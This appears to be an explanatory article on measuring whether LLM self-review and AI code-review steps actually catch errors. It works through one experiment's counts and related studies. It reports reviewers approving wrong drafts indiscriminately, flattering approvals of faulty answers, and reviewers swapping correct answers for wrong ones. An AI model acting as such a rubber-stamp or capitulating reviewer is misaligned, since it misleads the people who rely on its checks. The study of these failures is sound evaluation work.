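# Detecting rubber-stamp self-review in language model pipelines

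## What a self-review step is and four ways it can be empty

Companies that build products on large language models often use a pipeline, a fixed series of calls to one or more models, in which one call writes a draft and a later call checks it. Developers add the check to catch mistakes before the draft reaches a customer, a database or a running program. Some checks find errors that then get fixed, while others approve every draft. Both kinds can leave the same line in a log, so developers need to measure whether a check works.

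The author is the model, or model call, that writes the draft. Research papers also call it the generator, executor or solver. The reviewer is the model or call that judges the draft, and it may also write a critique or a new version. A self-review is a step in which one model fills both roles, in one conversation or two. A review is a rubber stamp if its approval does not depend on whether the draft is right, or if its objections do not affect the result.

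Suppose a user asks for a function that checks whether a given year is a leap year. The model writes one that tests only whether the year is divisible by 4. The function works for 2024 but fails for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The pipeline sends the function back to the model to check for errors. The model replies that the code looks correct, and the pipeline delivers the faulty function. If the reply had pointed out the error for 1900, the pipeline would have sent that objection back to the model, requested a new version and delivered that instead.

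You can't detect the mistake from the wording of the reply, because a careful reviewer would have written the same words about a function that worked. Judging the reply requires ground truth, which is the right answer as established by some means outside the pipeline (here, the calendar). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with ground truth attached, which researchers can use to score different systems in the same way. A model picks its words partly by chance, so it tends to give different answers to the same request. Because of this random variation between runs, a pipeline may do better with a review step than without one through luck alone.

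An experiment in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how researchers handle all three. It used 100 olympiad mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, all with plain numbers as answers so that a program could grade them. Every reviewer saw the same single solution to each problem, so luck in the drafting could not favour one reviewer over another, though chance still affected the reviews and revisions. Practitioners sometimes make use of this chance variation. A maintainer of Sashiko, an open-source system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, wrote in the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements* that running the same review several times and combining the results improves its quality.

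### The forms a review step takes

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer returns only a verdict, and the pipeline lets the draft through or holds it back. Software projects use this form for pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that need approval before they are merged. Under the contributor guide of Apache Doris, an open-source database, an AI review can be recorded as passed only if it finished, used a sufficiently capable model, and approved the code with no serious finding. The code also must not have changed in the meantime. The guide describes the comment that records the pass as a receipt for the review of one particular version, and a human reviewer still has to approve the code.

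Other pipelines use a critique followed by a revision. Tanveer's is about as simple as this form gets. The reviewer receives the problem and the solution, answers ACCEPT or REJECT, and gives written reasons. If the reviewer rejects the solution, the author gets it back with the critique and revises it once. The final answer is the revision, or the original solution if the reviewer accepted it.

The reviewer in such a pipeline may or may not see how the draft was produced. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a method in which it does not. A user works with a model in one session until a document or piece of code is ready, then copies only the finished text into a new session, where the reviewer has neither the earlier conversation nor the instructions that led to the draft. The user prompts the reviewer to check for factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended setting,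 possible misreadings and omissions, then revises the text in either session based on the findings.

A reviewer can also read the draft and write the final answer itself. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) studies this arrangement. Given the leap-year function, such a reviewer would return its own version, which might be corrected or identical to the draft. The reviewer may not state any objections separately, so an outsider has to compare the two versions to learn whether the review changed anything.

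Finally, some checks happen without a second call. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often return to an earlier step and test it. A model might draft the leap-year rule, test it on 1900, and correct the error before the user sees any code. The draft and the review are then in the same text, and the pipeline has no verdict to log.

### Four kinds of empty review

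**The review may never take place.** The reviewer may receive an empty input, or its reply may be cut off or unreadable, and the surrounding software then treats the lack of an objection as approval. Engineers call this behaviour fail-open, and it is common even in careful work. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), an experiment on how models hand tasks to one another, counts an unreadable verdict from its checker as no objection, on the grounds that a monitor that produced no verdict would have the same effect in practice. It also counts these cases separately.

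The separate count keeps readers from mistaking a technical fault for a reviewer's opinion. Tanveer also recorded empty and unreadable reviews as acceptances. In an initial run, a provider's rate limit cut off one reviewer's output on 29 percent of the problems. Tanveer shortened the input to all the reviewers and reran every review, but 16 percent of that reviewer's replies were still unreadable and went into the results as acceptances.

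Vladimir Mikhalev, an engineer who maintains a collection of container images (packaged programs, each fixed at a particular version), has a model review every proposed update. The model compares the new version's release notes with the configuration file and begins its review with a verdict that the update is safe, that it "needs attention", or that nobody should install it without supervision. A script found the notes by checking a short table of exceptions and, if the image wasn't listed, guessing the address of the software's repository from the image's name. Mikhalev (2026) reports in *AI Reviews That Read Nothing* that a check of those addresses in September found 34 of 100 that led to no existing repository, so the model would have written its next review of those images without any release notes. Earlier that month, a single release of one product, Dify, had produced four such reviews.

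All four Dify reviews carried the verdict "needs attention", and every review that met a missing repository stated in its last section that the notes were unavailable, so these were not false approvals. But people read the top line, which was not a judgement of the upgrade. Mikhalev traces the fault to the script, not the model. The fixed script accepts an address only if the repository exists and contains the version in use, and it returns a distinct result when GitHub, which hosts the code, does not respond.

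*Bounded Loops* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its definitions. A check returns PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY, where INCAPACITY means that the check could not reach a judgment. The paper allows INCAPACITY only when someone has invoked the check wrongly or when a reference file the check depends on is missing or unreadable. An empty file submitted by the author does not qualify. On this view, an empty draft is a finding about the draft, and a pipeline that records it as a technical failure loses that finding.

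**Approval of whatever arrives.** The reviewer receives the draft and returns a readable verdict, but the verdict hardly varies. The weakest reviewer in Tanveer's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve almost none of the problems by itself. It rejected only 2 of 100 solutions, although 48 were wrong. The final answers were the same as with no review, but the process used twice as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge). With the original, longer prompt, this model had returned mostly empty text. With the shortened prompt, it wrote fluent, hedged prose and still accepted nearly everything. A log of only the verdicts would show little difference between these failures, though the empty text calls for a technical fix and the indiscriminate approval calls for a better reviewer.

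**Objections that nobody acts on.** A reviewer might point out the problem with 1900 and the author might return the same function. When Tanveer used the same model as author and reviewer, the reviewer rejected 59 of the 100 solutions, and 24 of the revisions gave an identical answer. Ignoring the reviewer did no harm in 15 of those 24 cases, because the original answer was right. In three cases the author did change a right answer after an objection, each time to a wrong one. A pipeline can therefore look safe because the author ignores bad advice, but the same tendency will make it ignore good advice too.

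**Changes made without regard to error.** A review step can also make many edits without telling faulty drafts from sound ones. For example, a reviewer might rewrite correct and incorrect leap-year functions equally often. Counting edits would make this step look the most diligent, even though only some of the edits are repairs.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* documents a related failure, in which reviewers that write the final answer replace their own correct answer with a wrong one after seeing a wrong draft. The experimenters took questions that the reviewer had answered correctly on its own and the author model had got wrong, then showed the reviewer the author's draft. Across 11 pairings of models, reviewers kept 306 of 468 correct answers in mathematics and 218 of 493 on knowledge questions. As a control, the experimenters showed reviewers their own earlier answers instead,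 and they kept 467 and 449. In one pairing, Ministral-8B reviewed Qwen3-8B's drafts and changed all 22 of its correct answers, 20 of them to Qwen3-8B's answer. From outside the pipeline, many of these cases would look like approvals because the final answer matches the wrong draft.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

Approval counts alone are a poor way to detect rubber-stamping. If an author's drafts are right 98 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 98 of them and a reviewer that approves everything approves 100, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. In Tanveer's data, the most selective reviewer, a model called gpt-oss-20b, approved 51 of the 52 right solutions, and the nearly inert Llama model approved all 52. They differed mainly on the 48 wrong solutions, where gpt-oss-20b rejected 27 and Llama rejected two. A low approval rate doesn't prove that a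 review is good either, because the self-review that rejected 59 solutions rejected 18 right ones. Researchers therefore use separate rates for right and wrong drafts, since comparing the two shows whether a reviewer's verdicts depend on correctness.

Studies of human code review run into the same difficulty. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that only 1 in 23 had received a formal request for changes. The company, which sells a tool meant to make reviewers read more closely, concluded that reviewers almost never refuse anything. But the low rate could also mean that the code was good, and a sample of merged pull requests leaves out every proposal that a reviewer stopped for good. Reviewsaur also counted 509 approvals that arrived faster than anyone could have read the change. That count is better evidence because it bears on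 whether reviewers read the code, though it is small compared with the whole sample.

An approval without comments is similarly hard to interpret. Vivian Voss, writing on software practice, observes that a considered approval and an automatic one look identical to a later auditor or engineer. Voss cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which 64.7 percent of pull requests were approved without a single comment. The study also found that pull request authors pushed more late changes after these silent approvals. This suggests less careful reading, but the evidence for it came from outside the approval record.

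### How common self-review has become

The question has become more pressing as programmers hand more of their coding to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47 percent of respondents to a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey drew on 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has a commercial interest in making review seem under strain. These organisations do not necessarily rely on self-review alone, since 82 percent of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

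Vendors and large projects are giving AI reviews more formal weight. GitHub's assistant Copilot can now review pull requests that bots open, including those from Copilot's own coding agent, according to *Copilot code review* (GitHub, 2026). Days later, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) announced that administrators can let a Copilot approval count toward the number a project requires, though the setting is off by default. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers, according to *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (InfoQ, 2026). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team is trying to minimize human review time without increasing the number of incidents or reversed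 changes.

Many organisations would struggle to notice an empty review. In the LeadDev survey, 24 percent of respondents said their organisations track no code review metrics, and only 22 percent said they track defects that escape into production. Most respondents (74 percent) always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. This guards against false alarms but does not catch a reviewer that approves everything, because that reviewer flags nothing for the person to verify.

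## How to measure whether a review step does any work

To measure a review step, a developer needs four facts about each draft: whether it was right, whether the reviewer rejected it, whether the answer then changed, and whether the final answer was right. Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems recorded all four for three reviewers and is small enough to work through by hand.

### One set of drafts, three reviewers

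*Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) collects 4,428 competition problems and rates their difficulty on a scale from 0 to 10. Tanveer drew the 100 problems at random from those that had numerical answers and were rated between 5 and 6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, acted as the author. It attempted each problem once and got 52 right.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also reviewed its own drafts. The other two reviewers were gpt-oss-20b, a mid-tier model from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the three.

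Tanveer showed every reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of each draft, with a note that earlier steps were missing, to keep gpt-oss-20b within its provider's rate limit. This cut gpt-oss-20b's unreadable reviews from 29 to 16 percent, and the other two reviewers had none. The remaining unreadable reviews count as approvals in the results. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as judges, records verdicts, refusals and malformed replies as separate outcomes, so a malformed reply never counts as a verdict.

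The table follows all 100 drafts through each review.

| What happened to the draft | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, approved | 7 | 21 | 46 |
| Wrong, rejected, repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected, changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected, answer unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right, approved | 34 | 51 | 52 |
| Right, rejected, damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
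| Right, rejected, answer unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answers after review | 58 | 64 | 52 |

### Whether the verdict depends on the draft

Recall is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects. Self-review rejected 41 of the 48 wrong drafts (85 percent), gpt-oss-20b rejected 27 (56 percent), and Llama rejected 2 (4 percent). A reviewer can reach perfect recall by rejecting everything, so recall means little without the false-rejection rate. This is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer rejects. Self-review rejected 18 of the 52 correct drafts (35 percent), gpt-oss-20b rejected 1 (2 percent), and Llama rejected none.

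A simple test for a rubber stamp is to subtract the reviewer's false-rejection rate from its recall. The result, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that guesses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using J to choose between models that act as judges, and suggest reporting it as balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

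In Tanveer's data, J is 0.51 for self-review, 0.54 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.04 for Llama. Even Llama's 0.04 may be luck, because it rejected only two drafts, and two random rejections would both have landed on wrong drafts about 23 percent of the time. Llama approved one solution that gave the answer 6 instead of 133, after restating the steps in polished language and calling them correct. By this measure, Llama is the only pure rubber stamp of the three, since self-review's verdicts depended on correctness almost as strongly as gpt-oss-20b's did.

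Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, found a clearer rubber stamp in the code of a working product, where a checker decides whether to publish an answer given the documents it should be based on. They tested the checker on 900 answers that human annotators had already compared with the documents, finding unsupported statements in 302. Running on a model called Ministral 14B, the checker accepted 291 of those 302 answers and 95.2 percent of the rest. Its recall was therefore under 4 percent and its false-rejection rate nearly 5 percent, which puts J slightly below zero. Of the answers it accepted, 33.8 percent had unsupported content, compared with 33.6 percent if the product had published everything.

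The model did better when Alpay and Alpay asked it only whether the documents supported every factual claim. It accepted 41 of the 302 bad answers, and the share of published answers with unsupported content fell to 9.3 percent. The stricter check also held back about a third of the good answers, so a developer would still have to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile. But J rose to about 0.53 with no change of model, so when a test detects a rubber stamp, the fault is in the combination of model and prompt.

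### What an objection or an approval is worth

Users of a pipeline can judge how far to trust a reviewer's objections by its precision, the share of rejected drafts that really are wrong. Precision was 41 of 59 for self-review (69 percent), 27 of 28 for gpt-oss-20b (96 percent) and 2 of 2 for Llama. Tanveer suggests that developers give precision more weight than recall when choosing a reviewer. Llama's perfect score is a reason for caution, since a reviewer that almost never objects can get one by chance.

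For approvals, the matching measure is the share of approved drafts that are right. The shares below are our calculations from Tanveer's counts and do not appear in the paper. Self-review approved 41 drafts, of which 34 were right (83 percent). gpt-oss-20b approved 72, of which 51 were right (71 percent), and Llama approved 98, of which 52 were right (53 percent). Before any review, 52 percent of drafts were right, so Llama's approval raised the chance that a draft was right by about one percentage point.

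*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference as a metric called verifier gain. It is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the author model's accuracy. It estimates how much a pipeline would improve if it replaced each rejected draft with new ones until the reviewer accepted one. In tests of 37 models, the gain was smallest when a model verified its own answers. By contrast, the gain in Tanveer's counts was larger for self-review (31 points) than for gpt-oss-20b (19 points).

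The unreadable reviews could account for that reversal. Of gpt-oss-20b's 72 approvals, 16 contained no verdict, and Tanveer does not report how many of those were on wrong drafts. If all 16 were, its actual approvals were right in 51 of 56 cases, or 91 percent. If none were, they were right in 35 of 56, or about 63 percent. Its recall on the drafts it managed to review is similarly uncertain, between 56 and 84 percent. These ranges are too wide to show which reviewer's approval was worth more, so a pipeline loses important information when it records technical failures as approvals.

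Precision and the value of an approval both depend on how good the author is. Suppose the author had been right on 90 of the 100 problems and self-review had kept the same recall and false-rejection rate, and therefore the same J of 0.51. It would have rejected eight or nine wrong drafts and about 31 right ones, so nearly four in five of its objections would have been mistaken. Its approvals would have been right almost 98 percent of the time, mostly because the author was usually right. The value of an approval should therefore always appear next to the author's accuracy without review.

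### What happens after an objection

The revision rate is the share of drafts whose answer differs after the review step. It was 35 percent for self-review, 24 percent for gpt-oss-20b and zero for Llama. Developers can calculate it from logs without ground truth, but it counts good and bad changes alike. Only 9 of the 35 changes under self-review were repairs. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports revision rates from 1.3 to 21 percent in other pipelines, with between 53 and 94 percent of revisions ending in a wrong answer.

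Uptake is the share of objections after which the answer changes. The author changed its answer after 35 of the 59 objections from self-review (59 percent), 24 of the 28 from gpt-oss-20b (86 percent) and neither of the two from Llama. The way a system passes on criticism may also affect uptake. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that uptake of useful critiques was 33.6 percent in one multi-agent design and 93.5 percent in another.

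The remaining measures concern the quality of the changes. A repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, damage does the reverse, and a miscorrection replaces one wrong answer with another. A published repair rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Self-review's nine repairs are 15 percent of all its rejections, 22 percent of its justified rejections, and 26 percent of the rejections after which the answer changed. For gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding rates are 43, 44 and 50 percent.

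The choice affects the conclusion. The gap between 15 and 43 percent, measured over all rejections, is statistically significant (p = 0.0074), but the gap between 26 and 50 percent, measured over changed answers, is not (p = 0.096). Tanveer therefore draws a firm conclusion only about which drafts the reviewers reject. Self-review rejected 17 correct drafts that gpt-oss-20b did not, and the reverse never happened. It remains unclear whether gpt-oss-20b's critiques also led to better revisions.

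The table gives the repair and miscorrection rates as shares of the wrong drafts that the reviewer rejected, and the damage rate as a share of the correct drafts that it rejected.

| Measure | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision rate | 35/100 (35%) | 24/100 (24%) | 0/100 (0%) |
| Recall | 41/48 (85%) | 27/48 (56%) | 2/48 (4%) |
| False-rejection rate | 18/52 (35%) | 1/52 (2%) | 0/52 (0%) |
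| Precision of objections | 41/59 (69%) | 27/28 (96%) | 2/2 |
| Uptake | 35/59 (59%) | 24/28 (86%) | 0/2 |
| Repair rate | 9/41 (22%) | 12/27 (44%) | 0/2 |
| Miscorrection rate | 23/41 (56%) | 12/27 (44%) | 0/2 |
| Damage rate | 3/18 (17%) | 0/1 | no cases |
| Approved drafts that are right | 34/41 (83%) | 51/72 (71%) | 52/98 (53%) |

### How the rates add up to a change in accuracy

In a pipeline that revises only rejected drafts, a wrong draft becomes right only if the reviewer rejects it and the revision repairs it. The share of all drafts that take this path is the error rate times recall times the repair rate. A right draft becomes wrong only if the reviewer rejects it and the revision damages it, which happens to a share equal to the author's accuracy times the false-rejection rate times the damage rate. Miscorrections and unchanged answers have no effect on the score. This gives an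 accounting identity:

change in accuracy = (error rate × recall × repair rate) − (share right × false-rejection rate × damage rate)

For self-review, the first product is 0.48 × 41/48 × 9/41 = 0.09 and the second is 0.52 × 18/52 × 3/18 = 0.03. The difference is 0.06, which matches the observed rise from 52 to 58 right answers. For gpt-oss-20b the products are 0.12 and 0, and for Llama both are 0.

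The identity always holds for the data that supplied the rates, because the denominators cancel. It is useful for finding where a review step loses its value. Self-review missed only seven wrong drafts. If it had caught those too, the author would have repaired one or two more at its usual rate. Far more repairs were lost after rejection, since 32 of the 41 wrong drafts that self-review rejected stayed wrong. If the author had repaired those 41 at its rate with gpt-oss-20b's critiques, it would have fixed about 18 instead of nine. This estimate is rough because the additional drafts that self-review caught may have been harder to fix.

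A pipeline can also repair errors well but miss many of them. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derive the same identity for a pipeline in which a program checks a model's claims against scientific databases and gives the model the correct value when a claim fails. The model repaired between 80 and 97 percent of flagged errors, but recall ranged from 19 to 94 percent depending on the type of claim. For molecular formulas, an error rate of 22 percent, recall of 82 percent and a repair rate of 97 percent predict that 4.5 percent of formulas will still be wrong, and the observed figure was 4 percent. Repair was easy because the program supplied the answer, whereas Tanveer's reviewers supplied reasons and the author still had to solve an olympiad problem.

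When a reviewer writes the final answer itself and gives no separate verdict, recall and the false-rejection rate can't be calculated. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) instead measures the share of wrong answers that become right and the share of right answers that become wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had made a similar split between right answers kept and wrong answers fixed. In Tanveer's self-review, 9 of 48 wrong answers became right (19 percent) and 3 of 52 right answers became wrong (6 percent).

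A review step improves accuracy only if its correction rate exceeds its corruption rate multiplied by the ratio of right drafts to wrong ones. Reitich points out that this ratio is 3 when the author is right 75 percent of the time and 19 when it is right 95 percent of the time, so a review step that helps a mediocre author can harm a good one. At the correction and corruption rates for self-review, the gain would disappear once the author's accuracy reached about 76 percent. That figure is only illustrative, because Reitich also found that the rates change with the task and with what the model sees.

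Papers that report only accuracy before and after review don't show how many wrong answers the review fixed or how many right answers it spoiled. Reitich gives an example from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. Those totals are consistent with self-correction fixing none of the nine initially wrong answers and spoiling eight right ones, or fixing all nine and spoiling 17.

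A reviewer's own test score can't replace counts of how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right answers it spoils. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed the answers of a third model, which had 786 right. Haiku-4-5 fixed 98 answers and spoiled 122, leaving 762 right. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 93 and spoiled 66, leaving 813 right. The two models fixed almost the same number of errors, so the difference in the final scores came from how often they spoiled right answers.

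### Which drafts need grading

Ground truth is hard to obtain outside benchmarks, but measuring the change in accuracy doesn't require it for every answer. Answers that the review leaves unchanged cannot affect the result, so a developer who wants only the net effect can grade just the answers that changed. For Tanveer's self-review, that would have meant grading 35 problems instead of 100.

Grading only changed answers takes less work, but it cannot measure recall, because the errors that a rubber stamp approves are among the unchanged answers. A developer who wants to estimate recall has to grade some approved drafts too, and a random sample is enough. Bui and Mai illustrate a similar limitation with 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. Two ways of producing the final answer disagreed on five reports, and checking those five proved that the two were exactly tied, but checking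 all 48 revealed that each was right on only eight.

### How an unresponsive author makes a poor reviewer look safe

Self-review damaged only three right answers because the author ignored most of its mistaken objections, a tendency that Tanveer calls revision inertia.

One of the three damaged answers was to a problem about counting the circles that pass through a set of points. The author had correctly answered 17. The reviewer cited a theorem about triangles and objected that the 17 groups of three points would not all give different circles, and the author changed its answer to 7. The objection was specific and sounded expert, so a reader could not have told from its tone that the author should ignore it.

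If the author had accepted all 18 mistaken objections and gone wrong each time, self-review would have ended with 52 + 9 − 18 = 43 right answers, well below the 52 without review. A fully obedient author would also have acted on the nine justified objections that the actual author ignored, but repairing all nine drafts would only have brought the total back to 52. The six-point gain therefore depended on the author resisting mistaken objections. A developer who switched to a more compliant author, or told the same author to follow every correction, could turn a harmless-looking review step into a harmful one. Developers can see this risk in advance from the false-rejection rate, but not from the damage count.

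However, the author kept its answer more often when the objection was mistaken. By Tanveer's counts, it changed its answer after 32 of the 41 justified objections (78 percent) and only 3 of the 18 mistaken ones (17 percent). It may have weighed the critiques and dismissed the bad ones, or it may have solved each problem again and reached the same answer where its original reasoning was sound. The counts can't distinguish these explanations, because no condition had the author try again without a critique.

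### How far the numbers can be trusted

With only 100 problems, some of the results could easily be chance. Self-review's six-point gain comes from nine repairs and three damages. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 15 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, the 12 repairs and no damages under gpt-oss-20b would occur about once in 2,000 trials, so that gain is much less likely to be chance. Tanveer does not claim that gpt-oss-20b beat self-review on final accuracy, because the gap between 64 and 58 could also be chance (p = 0.238).

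The two reviews that helped also used similar numbers of extra tokens for each additional right answer, roughly 26,000 with self-review and 24,000 with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer. The pipeline used 668 tokens per problem without review, 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with gpt-oss-20b.

The shortened drafts are a more serious problem for the rates themselves. A reviewer that saw only the last 2,000 characters could not catch a mistake in an earlier step unless its effects showed later, and it may have rejected some sound solutions because their justification was missing. Both problems would make a reviewer look worse than it would with the whole draft. The drafts were shortened in the same way for all three reviewers, but this may have affected some reviewers more than others.

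One author model wrote all the drafts, and the experiment used one reviewer prompt and allowed one revision. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes the author as a model for high-volume, low-cost work such as translation and classification, so it is far from the strongest available. A stronger author would leave fewer errors to find and might respond differently to criticism. The experiment also used only problems with numerical answers, so it left out proofs, where a reviewer has to judge an argument rather than compare a final number with its own.

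## The case that self-review corrects errors

In Tanveer's experiment, a model corrected nine of its own wrong answers with no outside help, even though it had the same knowledge the first time. People who expect self-review to work have several explanations for this, and some of their experiments showed much larger gains than Tanveer's.

### Why a second look could help

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. It is hard to write a sensible sentence that includes 30 given words, but anyone can check which words are missing. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's score on a task of this kind rose from 15 to 45 percent when it reviewed and revised its own sentences. Models are also fairly good at recognising the better of two answers. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), models chose correctly well over 90 percent of the time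 on a test of 221 pairs of replies, so the researchers had to write harder pairs.

Models also make slips, in which they give a wrong answer to a question they would usually get right. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that slips keep a model's first answers below its real ability. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, express the idea as a formula:

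accuracy of one answer = λ(1 − h) + (1 − λ)h / (k − 1)

Here λ is the chance that the answer the model is inclined to give is right, h is the chance that it slips and gives a different one, and k is the number of possible answers. If λ is 0.8, h is 0.1 and k is 5, the model scores 72.5 percent instead of 80. A review that undid every slip would recover the 7.5 points. But a developer could recover most of those points without review by asking the question many times and taking the most common answer, because random slips scatter over different wrong answers.

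A second pass also lets the model do more computation on the problem, since it does a roughly fixed amount for each token it writes. The written critique then gives the model more text to draw on for its final answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Under this explanation, the critique can help without finding an error, since any useful further reasoning would have the same effect.

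Finally, a reviewer can check a draft against a written standard one requirement at a time, while the author has to meet them all at once.

### Two early methods

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built their method around a written standard of this kind, a short list of principles they called a constitution. They started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model, in the same conversation, to identify anything harmful or illegal in its last reply. The model answers that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When asked to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advises the user against breaking in.

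The researchers repeated these two steps several times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time, and trained a model on the final replies. They report that the replies became less harmful as the model revised them repeatedly, and that writing a critique first worked better than revising directly. In a second stage of training, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to ones that Anthropic had trained on human judgements of harm, but that result reflects both stages, so it can't be credited to self-review alone.

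The prompts made this an easy case for self-review. Most of the drafts were harmful, so even a reviewer that objected to every draft could have done well, because there were few good ones to make worse.

Self-Refine applies the same loop to ordinary tasks and uses the result directly, without training. One model uses three prompts, each with a few worked examples. The first prompt is for writing a draft. The second is for giving feedback that points to a specific part of the draft and proposes a concrete action. The third is for writing a new version, and it includes all the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that the work is good enough, or after four rounds. In one example, the model writes a draft that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. It then criticizes this method as slow, suggests the formula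 n(n+1)/2, and uses the formula in its revision.

Madaan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on seven tasks and report an average gain of about 20 points. The largest gain was in writing dialogue, where judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply in 74.6 percent of head-to-head comparisons and its original in 25.4 percent, but a preferred reply need not have corrected an error. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up, a more objective measure, rose less, from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. More than half of the improvement in the word-list task came in the first of three rounds.

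Self-review produced almost no gain in school mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong. GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1 percent and ChatGPT from 74.8 to 75.0. Madaan and colleagues found that 94 percent of ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good". About a quarter of its drafts were wrong, so even if every objection was justified, the review would have caught only about 24 percent of the errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points, so the model could fix some of its mistakes, and the review failed mainly at finding them.

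### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Huang and colleagues reported that self-correction made models less accurate. Liu and colleagues replied that the problem was how researchers had asked models to correct themselves, and they blamed leading prompts and the temperature setting. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next token.

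In one example, a model correctly answers "field" when asked where someone could find a snake in tall grass. When told to find problems with its answer and then improve it, the model responds that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" when given a neutral prompt to check whether the answer is the most appropriate one. A prompt that assumes an error can therefore raise the false-rejection rate, and a developer can fix that by rewording the prompt, without changing the model.

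Higher temperatures should make self-review less reliable, because a review depends on a yes-or-no decision and more randomness makes the model choose the less probable answer more often. Liu and colleagues found that higher temperatures harmed self-correction in GPT-3.5 and had less effect on GPT-4. GPT-4's answers still varied a good deal even at a temperature of zero.

With both adjustments, the gains were small. GPT-3.5 scored 75.92 percent on a test of 1,221 common-sense questions when it explained its reasoning in its drafts. Review raised that to 76.00 percent, a gain of one question, when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49 percent, a gain of seven, when it reasoned first. When the drafts didn't include reasoning, a review that reasoned first raised the score from 75.35 to 75.92 percent, the same score the model got by reasoning in the draft without a review.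 This match is consistent with the idea that the benefit comes from the extra reasoning. The results are good evidence that neutral prompts prevent harm, but weak evidence that self-review repairs many errors.

### Reviewing eight drafts and taking a vote

Bilal and colleagues report much larger gains from combining self-review with voting. Their method starts with eight independent solutions to a mathematics problem. In each of four rounds, the model extends or rewrites every solution, critiques the result, and writes a corrected version. A vote then selects the most common of the eight final answers. The same model performs every generation, critique, and correction step without access to the right answer.

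The researchers tested this with four fairly small models on five sets of competition-style problems. They compared it with a single answer, a plain vote over eight solutions, and a separate scoring model's pick of the best of eight. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Single answer | Vote over eight | Scoring model's pick of eight | Eight refined, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
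| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 25.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 20.0 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.2 | 20.5 | 23.3 | 24.9 |

The most striking result is for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH500 set, where a plain vote scored 29.4 percent and refinement scored 58.0 percent. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of the model scored 52.2 percent on the same set with a plain vote over 32 solutions. Some of the jump may therefore come from unusually poor first drafts, for example if the model often failed to state its answer in a form the grading program could read.

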